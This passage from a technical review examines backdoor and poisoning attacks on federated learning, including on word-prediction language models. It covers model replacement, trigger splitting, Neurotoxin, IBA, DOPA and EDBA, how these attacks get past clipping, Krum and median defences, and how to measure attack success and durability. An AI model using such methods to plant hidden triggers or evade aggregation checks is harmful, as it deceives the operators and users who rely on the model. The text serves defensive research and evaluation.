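where n is the number of updates in the average and η the server's learning rate. The formula leaves out the honest updates. That is reasonable late in training, when they largely cancel out, but not early on. If each of the nine honest clients sends +1, the same attack gives 5 + 29/10 = 7.9 and misses its target.

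Norm clipping removes the advantage of scaling. With a threshold of τ = 2, the server shrinks +20 back to +2 and the model moves to 5.2, as if the client had never scaled its update. With m compromised clients among n, the attacker can move the model by at most η·m·τ/n per round. To plant a backdoor, the attacker then needs a malicious model very close to the current one, more compromised clients, or more rounds. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier finding by Sun and colleagues that clipping and a little random noise largely stopped model replacement.

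Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. For image classification, 100 clients each held a share of CIFAR-10, and ten took part in each round. For word prediction, each of 83,293 Reddit users was a client, and 100 took part in each round. After a single update from one compromised client, the backdoor worked almost every time, and its success rate then declined gradually. Poisoning the client's data without scaling the update did not plant the backdoor in one round.

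In another single-shot test, one client planted ten word-prediction backdoors at once. Each made the model complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Immediately after the attack, the model gave the chosen word at least 90% of the time for every sentence, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. The model predicts the next word correctly about 19% of the time, so a loss of one percentage point would be about a twentieth of its accuracy. Its accuracy fluctuated from round to round even without an attack, which makes a loss of this size hard to notice.

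Each additional sentence made the malicious update larger and so more likely to be clipped. In a test with 1,000 clients per round, clipping and noise, some backdoors still worked when 50 of the clients were compromised. With a clipping threshold of 15, however, five of the ten sentences dropped out because their updates were too large. Thresholds low enough to stop the attack altogether also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

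An attacker with several clients can repeat the attack. In the word-prediction task, about eight compromised clients out of 80,000 were enough for an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. The paper gives two different figures for the number needed for ordinary data poisoning: 400 clients in the introduction and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in the results section. Either way, model replacement needed at least 50 times fewer.

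To get past servers that look for unusual updates, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the malicious model with a two-part objective like the one in Baruch and colleagues' backdoor search. The second part penalises whatever the server's test would flag, such as distance from the current model. Secure aggregation makes this disguise unnecessary. If Krum selects a malicious update, that update needs no scaling, because no other updates dilute it.

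### Natural and artificial triggers

Backdoors also differ in what someone must do to set them off once the model is in use.

| Trigger | Example | What must happen when the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Natural feature (semantic) | Green cars, or the opening words of a sentence | Nothing; ordinary users set it off |
| Physical object (semantic) | An unusual hat that only the attacker owns | Someone must put the object in the scene |
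| Fixed pattern (artificial) | A bright square in the corner of an image | Someone must edit the image |
| Optimised pattern (artificial) | Faint noise calculated to influence the model | Someone must edit the image, sometimes with noise made for that image |

Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider semantic backdoors more dangerous because nobody has to edit the digital input. In their example, a car classifies a certain billboard advertisement as a stop sign. An attacker using physical stickers would have to alter hundreds of billboards to get the same effect, whereas a semantic backdoor would work on all of them, in every car that runs the model.

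They are more dismissive of artificial triggers. An attacker who can edit an image when the model is in use could often fool an unmodified model with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it, so planting a backdoor takes extra work during training for a similar result. This argument is weaker for a simple fixed pattern, which anyone can add to any image without access to the model or further calculation.

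Semantic triggers are harder to test because a dataset may contain few examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted three backdoors that made an image model classify certain cars as birds. The triggers were green cars (30 images in CIFAR-10), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of striped walls (12). The researchers kept back three images of each kind for testing and made 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them, so the success rate of nearly 100% is based on only three photographs per backdoor. They also arranged the data so that no honest client held an image with the chosen feature. When honest clients held similar images, the attack still worked but the backdoor faded faster.

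Model replacement also succeeded with a pixel pattern as the trigger, but the compromised client needed 20,000 ordinary images. With fewer images, the backdoored model classified most inputs as birds. Data poisoning without model replacement left the success rate at 10%, the level of random guessing.

### How honest training erases a backdoor

The one-parameter model reproduces fading. Suppose the attack has moved w from 5 to 7, and each round of honest training then removes a tenth of the remaining distance back to 5. Half the displacement is gone after seven rounds. If honest clients seldom change this parameter and remove only a hundredth per round, the same loss takes 69 rounds.

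Norm clipping makes this difference more important. When honest training removes a tenth of the displacement per round, an attacker who can push the parameter by only 0.2 once every ten rounds never gets it more than about 0.31 away from 5, because most of each push disappears before the next. When honest training removes only a hundredth per round, the pushes accumulate, and the 32nd reaches the full displacement of 2.

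The Reddit tests are consistent with this. Word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, make up 94% of that model's parameters, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. Backdoors that relied on common sentences faded sooner than those that relied on rare ones. Backdoors planted in the first rounds of training, when honest updates are large and similar to one another, also faded quickly, while those planted later tended to last.

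A backdoor can fade and then return. In the image task, the success rate dropped soon after the attack and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's small training steps, which lead to a backdoored model surrounded mostly by models without the backdoor. Honest updates first move the shared model out of that small region, and further training often brings the backdoor back. A single measurement shortly after an attack can therefore make the backdoor look less durable than it is.

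### Splitting the trigger among clients

Most early attacks gave every compromised client the same trigger. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced a distributed backdoor attack that splits the trigger among four clients, each of which trains on images carrying one part. The attacker later uses the complete trigger, which worked better than any of its parts even though no client had trained on it.

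In a single-shot test on MNIST, four clients each planted one part of a trigger, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. In a comparison test, one client planted the whole trigger in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the divided trigger still worked 89% of the time and the undivided one 21%. The two attacks altered nearly the same total number of pixels, but the divided attack submitted four scaled updates, while the undivided attack submitted one. Some of the divided attack's advantage may therefore come from repetition rather than from splitting the trigger.

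Only ten clients took part in each round of this test, but each compromised client had to multiply its update by 100 because the server used a learning rate (η) of 0.1, applying only a tenth of the average update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image tests had the same effective rate. This low rate should also make honest clients overwrite a backdoor more slowly, so backdoors in these tests may last longer than they would at η = 1.

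Scaling reduced main-task accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a scaling factor of 110 lowered it to 2.75% in the attack round. Accuracy generally recovers within a few rounds, but an operator who checks the model after each round would almost certainly notice such a drop. The attack also performed poorly when all four clients sent scaled updates in the same round, because the combined updates changed the model too much.

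Dividing a trigger among clients can also make each update less conspicuous. When the server used an approximate geometric median, updates from the four clients with parts of the trigger lay closer to the median than updates from a client with the whole trigger. On Tiny-ImageNet, the divided attack succeeded under this rule, while the undivided attack failed for at least 80 rounds. The compromised clients took part in every round of that test, so it is weak evidence of how the attack would perform in a large cross-device federation.

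Xie, Huang and colleagues also give direct evidence of what honest training overwrites. For a loan-classification model, they built some triggers from input features that mattered little to the main task and others from features that mattered a lot. Twenty rounds after the attack, the triggers built from less important features still worked 85.7% of the time, while those built from important features never worked.

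Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, extended the division by using every combination of the four parts except the empty one and the full set. This gave 2⁴ − 2 = 14 local triggers, and a different compromised client planted each one in a single scaled update. On three image datasets, the success rate 120 rounds later was 34.9, 8.8 and 56.8 percentage points above the baseline. But the attacker needed 14 of the 100 clients, a large share for a method meant to make an attack more practical.

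### Rare inputs and seldom-changed parameters

If honest clients erase a backdoor by training on similar inputs, an attacker can choose inputs that honest clients rarely have. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues call these inputs edge cases. Formally, every chosen input x has probability P(x) ≤ p for some small positive p. The model would normally classify these inputs correctly, and the attacker doesn't need to alter them, so the result is a semantic backdoor with very few natural triggers.

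In three of the five tasks, the attacker tried to make the model label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, read sevens from old Swedish church records as ones, or mislabel people in traditional costumes. In the two text tasks, the attacker tried to make the model classify positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, or end sentences about Athens with an unpleasant word. The federations ranged from 200 to 80,000 clients, and the server sampled between ten and 100 of them per round.

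Compromising 0.5–1% of clients was enough to plant these backdoors. Even data poisoning worked without any scaling, provided the attacker mixed edge cases with ordinary examples. This attack got past norm clipping and the geometric median but usually failed against Krum. A stronger version kept the malicious model within a fixed distance of the current one during training, so that clipping did not change its update. With careful adjustment, it got past all the defences in the study.

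The attack depends on how rare the inputs are among honest clients. When honest clients held half of the edge cases with correct labels, the backdoor became weaker in all five tasks, though it remained fairly strong. It weakened further when they held 90%. Researchers disagree about how often such inputs matter in deployed systems. Defenses against the attack can also exclude honest clients with unusual data. In one test, Krum never selected an update from the honest clients who held correctly labelled Southwest photographs.

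Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a backdoored model exists close to the original. If perturbations of at most ε can fool a network on k chosen inputs, then changing the weights of one layer by at most

ε · √k / ρ

makes the network give the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs, while its outputs on the training examples stay the same. Here ρ measures how distinct the examples look to that layer. The bound grows with k, much as additional sentences lengthened the update in the Reddit test. The proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, which is a demanding condition for a large dataset. It also leaves open whether an attacker can steer the average of many clients to that model.

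*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) relies on parameters that honest clients rarely change much, instead of on rare inputs. A small number of parameters account for most of the size of an honest update. A compromised client receives the new model, so it can see which parameters changed most in the previous round. It then trains on the backdoor without changing those parameters, which makes later honest updates less likely to erase the backdoor. In the one-parameter example, this amounts to choosing the parameter that loses a hundredth per round over the one that loses a tenth.

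The server in these tests always used norm clipping. In the main Reddit test, with ten of 8,000 clients per round, the backdoor made the model insult groups of people when completing common sentence openings about them. A backdoor's lifespan is the number of rounds its success rate stays above a chosen threshold after the attack ends. With a threshold of 50%, the lifespan was 67 rounds with Neurotoxin and 11 without it. Shorter triggers were harder to preserve by the ordinary method. With a single common word as the trigger, the lifespan was 122 rounds with Neurotoxin and 32 without it.

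These backdoors took a long time to plant. Every attack in the study used at least 40 rounds, and the single-word attack used 80, with one compromised client per round. Neurotoxin also helps only when the ordinary attack can plant the backdoor on its own. Random noise cut the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, while the ordinary attack's fell less, from 17 to 13. Zhang, Panda and colleagues explain that honest updates already disturb the parameters the ordinary attack uses, whereas the noise is a new disturbance to those Neurotoxin uses.

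### Fitting the trigger to the model

The attacks described so far choose a trigger and train the model to respond to it. Later attacks also adapt the trigger to the model, so the model has to change less and the malicious updates can be smaller. A3FL, from 2023, is an influential example. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that the A3FL attacker optimises the trigger together with an adversarial model that simulates how training will change the shared model. The aim is for the trigger to still work after the server combines the updates.

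*IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses a second neural network, G, to produce a different trigger for each image. The triggered version of an image x is x + G(x), with no pixel changed by more than ε. The attacker first trains G to fool the current model, sending only honest updates in the meantime. The compromised client then trains the model to respond to these triggers, while ε shrinks from 0.3 to 0.05 to make the changes hard to see. Following Neurotoxin, IBA also concentrates the backdoor in parameters that ordinary training seldom changes.

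In the tests, one compromised client took part every ten rounds, alongside honest clients from a population of 200. The table gives success rates at the end of the attack and 250 rounds later.

| Dataset and attack | When the attack stopped | 250 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IBA | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| MNIST, DBA | 99.7% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, IBA | 87.5% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DBA | 69.6% | 42.6% |

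DBA had four compromised clients here but didn't scale their updates, so it was weaker than in its original single-shot tests. IBA also did poorly against Krum, under which its basic version reached only 27% on CIFAR-10. Because G is trained to fool the model before any poisoning begins, some of IBA's success may come from the added noise rather than from a backdoor planted in the model.

### Longer lifespans from fewer clients

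Two attacks from 2025 combine optimised triggers with very limited access to training. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker control of one client out of 100. The server sampled ten clients per round and the attack lasted 50 rounds, so the compromised client would take part about five times on average. The attacker had no information about the server's defence or the other clients' updates.

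The client makes several copies of the shared model and trains each briefly on a different part of its own data, at a different learning rate. The copies stand in for the models that other clients might produce. The client then looks for one trigger that works on all of them, taking larger steps when similar changes would improve the trigger across the copies. Finally, it poisons its data with that trigger and sends the resulting update.

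Qin and colleagues began with a model already trained on clean data and measured the average success rate in the ten rounds after the attack. These are the results on CIFAR-10 for some of the aggregation rules, with mildly and extremely non-IID data.

| Aggregation rule | Mildly non-IID (α = 0.9) | Extremely non-IID (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100% | 100% |
| Median | 100% | 76% |
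| Trimmed mean | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 43% | 47% |
| FLTrust | 46% | 38% |

For most defences, average main-task accuracy during the attack stayed within about half a percentage point of its normal level. The success rate remained close to 100% for 2,000 rounds under geometric median aggregation, and the attack remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean. These periods are far longer than Neurotoxin's on Reddit, but Neurotoxin's triggers were ordinary phrases that honest users also type, whereas DOPA's trigger was a pattern built to work on many versions of the same image model. DOPA's persistence is therefore weaker evidence that the shared model retained something from five malicious updates.

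Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to make the backdoor last by separating it from the main task. Their attack, EDBA, adjusts the trigger to make the model's outputs for the triggered and clean versions of an image as different as possible. A compromised client then trains on triggered examples, with a penalty for moving far from the current model, and updates the trigger as the shared model changes. In text, where words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, the attacker inserts rare words at the positions that most affect the model's output.

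EDBA reached 95.7% on non-IID CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on Tiny-ImageNet when one of 200 clients attacked every ten rounds for 200 rounds. In a separate durability test on CIFAR-10, attackers took part for the first 400 rounds while the server used FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, discards suspicious ones and adds noise. The backdoor remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds after the attackers left. When Wang, Wang and colleagues added the trigger method to Neurotoxin and A3FL, those backdoors also lasted longer, so improvements in triggers and in training can reinforce each other.

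DOPA's trigger and EDBA's image triggers still require someone to alter the input when the model is in use. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns are unlikely to appear naturally, and they suggest research into more natural triggers, especially in text. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) proposes a semantics-aware backdoor attack on federated learning.

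## Measuring lost accuracy

Accuracy is the natural measure of a convergence-inhibition attack, but a training run produces one accuracy figure per round. Papers differ in how they reduce these figures to a single number, which baseline they use, and which defences they average over. These choices can change a result by more than the attack does.

### From many rounds to one number

Final accuracy is the model's accuracy after the last round, or its average over the last few rounds to smooth out chance swings. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) averaged the last ten of 50 rounds when testing a defence for federations without a central server. Best accuracy is the highest accuracy in any round. Test error is the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong, or 1 minus accuracy. Rounds to target is the number of rounds the model takes to first reach a chosen accuracy.

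Shejwalkar and colleagues define attack impact as the model's highest accuracy in any round without the attack minus its highest accuracy in any round under attack. Suppose a model reaches 82% accuracy without an attack and stays there, while under attack it climbs to 80% and then collapses to 10%. The attack impact is 2 percentage points by this definition, but 72 points if calculated from final accuracy. An operator who tests every version of the model and keeps the best one loses 2 points, while one who deploys the latest version loses 72.

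The distinction matters for Shejwalkar and colleagues' own results on plain averaging. With one client in 10,000 compromised, best accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. But the attacker in those tests multiplies its update by a factor such as 10²⁰, and they observe that a single such update stops all further learning. If the server samples 25 to 50 clients per round, it will pick a compromised one about once every 200 to 400 rounds. The 82.9% is therefore probably the best accuracy reached before a compromised client was picked, and final accuracy may have been much lower, so the result is weak evidence for their conclusion that plain averaging converges with high accuracy under attack.

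The measures also differ in which of the four meanings of failed convergence they can detect.

| Measure | Divergence | Slower learning | Small lasting loss | Worse solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy or test error | Yes | Only if the run stops early | Yes, if it exceeds chance variation | Yes |
| Best accuracy | Only if the model diverges before it has learned much | Only if the run stops early | Yes, if it exceeds chance variation | Yes, unless the model was better earlier |
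| Rounds to a target | Yes, if the model diverges before reaching the target | Yes | Reliably only if the target is above the level where the model settles | Reliably only if the target is above the level where the model settles |

Attack impact is calculated from accuracies, so it detects the same effects they do. None of these measures distinguishes a small lasting loss from a worse solution. To tell the two apart, researchers have to stop the attack and keep training, as El Mhamdi and colleagues did for 950 rounds.

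In the one-parameter model, the choice of target changes how severe an attack looks. When the attacker adds 0.05 to every combined update, w falls below 1 in round 28 instead of round 22, which looks like a mild slowdown. If the target is 0.4 instead, the attacked model never reaches it, because w settles at 0.5. Round counts are also hard to compare across training algorithms. For example, Khan and colleagues tuned FedAvg to exceed FedSGD's accuracy in 5% to 20% as many rounds.

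### The FLPoison scores

FLPoison, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, combines 15 attacks with 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms and two kinds of data split (IID and non-IID), for a total of 2,040 settings. It trains a small network, LeNet-5, on MNIST and a larger one, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Every client takes part in every round. In the FedOpt runs, four of the 20 clients are compromised.

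Eight of the 15 attacks inhibit convergence, and the other seven are targeted, most of them backdoors. The table shows the accuracy under each of these eight attacks, averaged over the defences, training algorithms and data splits.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Fang | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 56.4% | 65.5% |
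| Mimic | 93.7% | 65.5% |
| Min-Max | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Min-Sum | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| A Little Is Enough | 57.6% | 70.1% |

On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise lowered average accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%. This loss can be correctly reported as 20.9 percentage points, as 29% of the original accuracy, or as a 73% increase in the error rate, which rose from 28.8% to 49.7%. A reader who sees only one of these figures could easily misjudge the size of the effect.

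The relative figures can also change the comparison between datasets. On MNIST, noise removed 30% of the original accuracy, almost the same share as on CIFAR-10, but the MNIST error rate rose from 4.9% to 33.5%, an increase of 584%. Percentage points are the safest unit, provided the paper also gives the starting accuracy. The number of classes matters too, since a model that always gives the same answer still scores 10% on a balanced ten-class test. An attack could lower the CIFAR-10 average by about 61 points before accuracy fell below that level.

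Some of these averages are far from every result that went into them. The 57.3% for Min-Sum on MNIST is the average of 87.9% (FedSGD) and 91.0% (FedOpt) on IID data and 26.0% (FedSGD) and 24.5% (FedOpt) on non-IID data. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) likewise found, in about 1,500 trials, that an attack's effect depends on the dataset, the defence and the training algorithm.

### What an average over defences hides

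Random noise is the most damaging attack in the CIFAR-10 averages, and A Little Is Enough is the least damaging. But Khan and colleagues class Gaussian noise as a naive attack that can make a weak defence look robust, and Fang and colleagues found that a subtler form of noise had almost no effect on Krum, the trimmed mean or the median.

These results are compatible, because the FLPoison average includes defences that noise defeats easily. Zhang and colleagues write that Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the geometric median can handle noise and sign flipping, but that both attacks do considerable damage to defences that rely on basic outlier detection. A few defences that fail badly are enough to pull down an average over 17. The paper gives averages by attack and by defence but not the accuracy for each pair, so readers can't check how much each defence contributed to the average for noise.

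Zhang and colleagues also attribute the weak performance of A Little Is Enough on CIFAR-10 to the small shift, z, that the attack's own formula allows. With four of 20 clients compromised, the formula gives a z of only about 0.16. A low score for an attack may therefore reflect one choice of its parameters. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for such tests, reduces this problem by searching for the attack strength that moves the aggregation rule's output furthest from the mean of the honest clients' updates.

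Abed and colleagues publish accuracies for individual pairs. They divided PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, among 20 clients with non-IID data (α = 0.5), four of which were compromised. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Attack | Mean | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | Average of the four | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 45.5% | 76.9% | 76.2% | 69.0% | 77.6% |
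| A Little Is Enough | 77.0% | 55.3% | 76.2% | 75.1% | 70.9% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.7% | 44.2% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 67.2% | 75.4% |
| Min-Max | 75.6% | 46.4% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 67.2% | 75.6% |
| Fang | 76.8% | 41.9% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| Sign flipping | 67.9% | 42.5% | 67.7% | 68.2% | 61.6% | 68.2% |

A Little Is Enough raised accuracy by almost two points on average over the four rules, but only because accuracy rose by almost ten points under Krum. Accuracy fell slightly under the other three. The rise under Krum probably occurred because the malicious updates were close to the average of the honest ones. Their cosine similarity to the clients' common direction was 0.69, against 0.23 for a typical honest update (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Krum adopts a single client's update, so on non-IID data it may do better with a malicious update near the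 average than with an honest one from a client whose data are unusual.

The Fang attack also changes rank. It is the second most damaging attack on average, lowering accuracy by 3.9 points, but the loss is only 0.8 points if the operator uses the plain mean, the best of the four rules against it. Noise lowers accuracy by 1.8 points on average and by 2.2 against the best rule.

An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose the best rule for it, so each rule's worst result is more useful for making the choice. In these tests, the worst result was 67.9% for the mean, 41.9% for Krum, 67.7% for the trimmed mean and 68.2% for the median. The median did best on this measure, but its lead over the mean and trimmed mean is too small to mean much.

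González and colleagues use this idea in a measure they call worst-case maximal accuracy. For each attack in a chosen set, they take the best accuracy over all rounds, then report the lowest of these figures. They do this because a defence often does well against the attacks it was designed for and badly against others. Adding another attack to the set can lower the result but never raise it, so the result is an upper limit on accuracy in the true worst case. The measure can also miss a late collapse in accuracy, because it uses only the best round for each attack.

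Another way to summarise a defence is to report how far its accuracy falls below that of the best method in each setting. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that its rule, CRAFT, was the most accurate in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack and within 1.7 points of the most accurate in the other 11. This is a good test of how much accuracy an operator could lose by not choosing the best method, but it doesn't show whether the best method was itself accurate.

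### The accuracy cost of a defence

Attack impact is usually measured relative to the same aggregation rule without an attack, so it leaves out any accuracy lost by using the rule itself. This loss can be large. Without an attack, Krum reaches 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while plain averaging reaches 86.6%. If an attack then took one point from Krum and ten from plain averaging, Krum would have the smaller attack impact, but plain averaging would still be about 31 points more accurate.

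Other defences in Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison also lowered accuracy. The geometric median reached 84.6% accuracy and Bulyan 81.1%. Two defences that certify their predictions against a limited number of compromised clients reached 74.2% and 64.1%. A rule that takes a majority vote on the sign of each parameter's change reached 35.1%.

Readers can separate the two losses with a simple sum:

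total loss = (undefended accuracy − defended accuracy, both without an attack) + (defended accuracy without an attack − defended accuracy with it).

The first bracket is the accuracy lost to the defence itself, and the second is the attack impact. For Krum under the Fang attack on PathMNIST, the total is 32.0 + 3.7 = 35.7 points. For the median, it is 1.4 + 7.3 = 8.7 points. Krum leaves the operator with a much less accurate model than the median does, even though the attack impact on Krum is about half as large.

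Some papers seem to report the total as a single number. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) defines "accuracy decline impact" relative to training without malicious clients, and lists one such baseline for each dataset and data split. With that baseline, any accuracy lost because of the defence itself counts as damage from the attack. Zhang and colleagues use a different baseline, 71.2%, which is an average over all the defences. The weaker defences lower this average so much that FLTrust's average accuracy under the eight attacks, 72.0%, is slightly above it.

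How much accuracy a defence loses also depends on the data. On PathMNIST without an attack, Krum was 32 points below plain averaging on non-IID data and 9 points below it on IID data. *Compression Footprints* reports that, without an attack, CRAFT stays close to plain averaging on IID data, which is the easier case.

A fair baseline also has to be well trained. An attack on a badly tuned model may have a small impact simply because the model had little accuracy to lose. Khan and colleagues couldn't reproduce an earlier paper's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using its reported learning rate, so they used a rate ten times as high. Zhang and colleagues note that some defences needed a lower learning rate on non-IID data, so comparisons between those defences and others also reflect a difference in tuning.

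Part of a measured loss can come from missing honest data. On non-IID PathMNIST, Krum scored the same 44.20% at two different noise levels, so it probably rejected every noisy update in both runs. Its accuracy was still 1.3 points lower than without an attack, perhaps because it had four fewer honest updates to choose from. González and colleagues can avoid this problem by dividing the dataset among only the honest clients and then adding compromised ones. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the compromised clients were a fifth of the original federation, and their honest contribution disappeared when the attack began.

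### Accuracy for each client and each class

Overall accuracy counts every test example equally, so clients and classes with many examples dominate it. Suppose one client has 80 test images and the model gets 90% of them right, while four other clients have five images each and the model gets 40% of each client's images right. Overall accuracy is 80%, but the average of the five clients' accuracies is only 50%.

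Khan and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each client in FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in which each client is a different writer. They compromised 60 of the 300 clients and aggregated updates with the trimmed mean. Without an attack, overall accuracy was 82%, and the accuracies of individual clients were spread around that level. The Fang attack reduced overall accuracy to 66%, and most clients had an accuracy below that. Reporting only the 16-point drop would understate the harm to many clients.

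Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they applied FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after an attack. It raised overall accuracy to 74%, but when the server had misidentified a tenth or more of the honest and compromised clients, most clients stayed below 74%. Only two of the 50 defence papers they surveyed included any evaluation for individual clients.

Mean per-class accuracy is an alternative to overall accuracy that averages the accuracy on each class with equal weight. It equals overall accuracy when every class has the same number of test examples. To make the two differ, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class except class 0, then trained with the trimmed mean among 100 clients. The table compares the results with those for the original, balanced dataset.

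| Data and measure | Without attack | Under the Fang attack |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, overall | 70.8% | 42.7% |
| Balanced, class 0 | 75.8% | 17.3% |
| Imbalanced, overall | 68% | 48% |
| Imbalanced, mean per class | 52% | 27% |
| Imbalanced, class 0 | 86.2% | 64.3% |

The attack lowered overall accuracy by 20 points in the imbalanced model and 28 points in the balanced one. Class 0 accounts for much of the imbalanced model's apparent robustness, because the model lost only a quarter of its accuracy on that class. The figures imply that its average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from about 48% to 23%, a loss of more than half. Its mean per-class accuracy fell by almost half.

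The balanced results also show that a single average can mislead even when the classes are equal in size. Accuracy on class 0 fell by 58.5 points, twice the overall loss. A drop that large could matter a great deal if the class were a type of tumour.

### Chance differences between runs

Two training runs with the same settings can end with different accuracies, because the starting model, the data split, the order of the examples and the choice of compromised clients may all vary. Averaging accuracy over the last ten rounds reduces the variation within a run but not the variation between runs.

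Abed and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy can vary a lot between runs. They tested their defence on non-IID data against Gaussian noise of different strengths. Without any attack, accuracy was 77.6%. At the lowest noise strength, the defence detected only 2% of the noisy updates and accuracy was 74.7%. At sixteen times that strength, it detected all of them and accuracy was 77.2%. Abed and colleagues conclude that the faintest noise was too weak to do much harm, but accuracy in that run was almost three points lower than without an attack. Either very faint noise is surprisingly harmful or separate runs can differ by about three points. If runs can differ that much, many of the smaller differences in their results could be due to chance.

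Small gains in accuracy under attack are another warning sign, and the two below are not good evidence that an attack helped. On IID data, Krum's accuracy was 69.9% under both the noise and sign-flipping attacks and 69.5% without an attack. From Zhang and colleagues' averages for CIFAR-10, accuracy in the FedOpt runs works out to about half a percentage point higher under the A Little Is Enough attack than without it.

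Even a perfectly repeatable run has some uncertainty from the test set. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 71%, the standard error is about 0.45 points. Variation between runs adds to this. If single-run accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between one attacked run and one independent run without an attack has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so researchers could not distinguish an attack impact of one point from chance. With five runs of each kind, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.95 points. Giving each attacked run and its baseline the same starting model and data split can often reduce it further, because the effects of those choices largely cancel out.

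## Measuring whether a backdoor works and lasts

Researchers assess a backdoor by measuring its attack success rate (ASR) and tracking it after the attack ends. The ASR depends on which test inputs they count and on what the model would have done without the attack. The backdoor's measured lifespan depends on the same two things, on the ASR threshold below which they consider the backdoor gone, and on how long they keep tracking it.

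### Which inputs count

Let t be the attacker's chosen output. Only triggered inputs from other classes should count towards ASR, because the model can label inputs from class t correctly without any backdoor. If researchers leave those in, the measured rate is

q · r + (1 − q) · ASR,

where q is the share of test inputs in class t, and r is the share of those that the model labels t when they carry the trigger. With ten equal classes and r = 1, a backdoor that never works scores 10%. With two equal classes it scores 50%, and a backdoor with a true ASR of 60% scores 80%.

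Liu and colleagues left out the target class when they tested their combined-trigger attack. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, probably leaves it out too, since some of its success rates on CIFAR-10 are below 1%. The formula in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) instead covers each client's whole test set. The target there is class 0, so a client whose test set is 90% class 0 could score about 90% with no backdoor in its model.

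Papers also differ in which of the other classes they test the trigger on. Dao and colleagues point out that Neurotoxin's tests included a backdoor that made the model misclassify one particular class as another, whereas in most studies the trigger is meant to work on every class. A high ASR on one class is no evidence that the trigger works on the rest.

### What a clean model already does

Even without a backdoor, a model assigns the target label t to some fraction b of triggered inputs. For a small fixed pattern, b is usually low. For example, a CIFAR-10 model with 74% accuracy mislabels 26% of images. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it assigns t to about 3% of the images from other classes.

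The rate may be higher in other tasks. Dao and colleagues also tested the backdoor that completes a sentence about pasta with "delicious", a word that an honestly trained language model might sometimes produce anyway. Researchers should therefore report b or subtract it from the ASR, and measure it on triggered inputs, since the trigger can cause errors in a clean model.

In IBA, b can be large because the attacker trains its trigger-making network to fool the current model before any poisoning begins. In Dao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the triggers reached an ASR of up to 60% before poisoning and 100% by the end of the attack.

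A trigger that makes a clean model misclassify inputs is an adversarial example, not a backdoor. Dao and colleagues compare IBA's triggers to universal adversarial perturbations, which push many images towards one class because the model treats the perturbations as features of that class.

If b was 60%, subtracting it leaves 40 percentage points to attribute to the poisoning. Even this may overstate the poisoning's effect, because the attacker kept training the trigger network during the attack, and better triggers might have fooled a clean model more often too.

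A fairer comparison needs a second, clean model, trained for the same number of rounds without malicious updates. Applying the finished triggers to the clean model would show how much they depend on the poisoned model. Training a new trigger network against the clean model, with the same effort, would show what the attacker could have achieved without poisoning.

In a test with a version of Multi-Krum that was given the number of malicious updates, the server removed just over 80% of the malicious updates under both IBA and a fixed pattern. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 100% for IBA, compared with 12.2% for the fixed pattern.

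Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) found something similar in *BackDFL*, a benchmark for federations without a central server. On CIFAR-10, IBA reached at least 68% against all 13 defences, whether or not the data were IID. On IID traffic-sign images, six of the same defences held it below 10%. They attribute the difference to a weakness in CIFAR-10 that IBA exploits under any aggregation rule. IBA would also be expected to work under any rule if its triggers worked mainly as adversarial examples.

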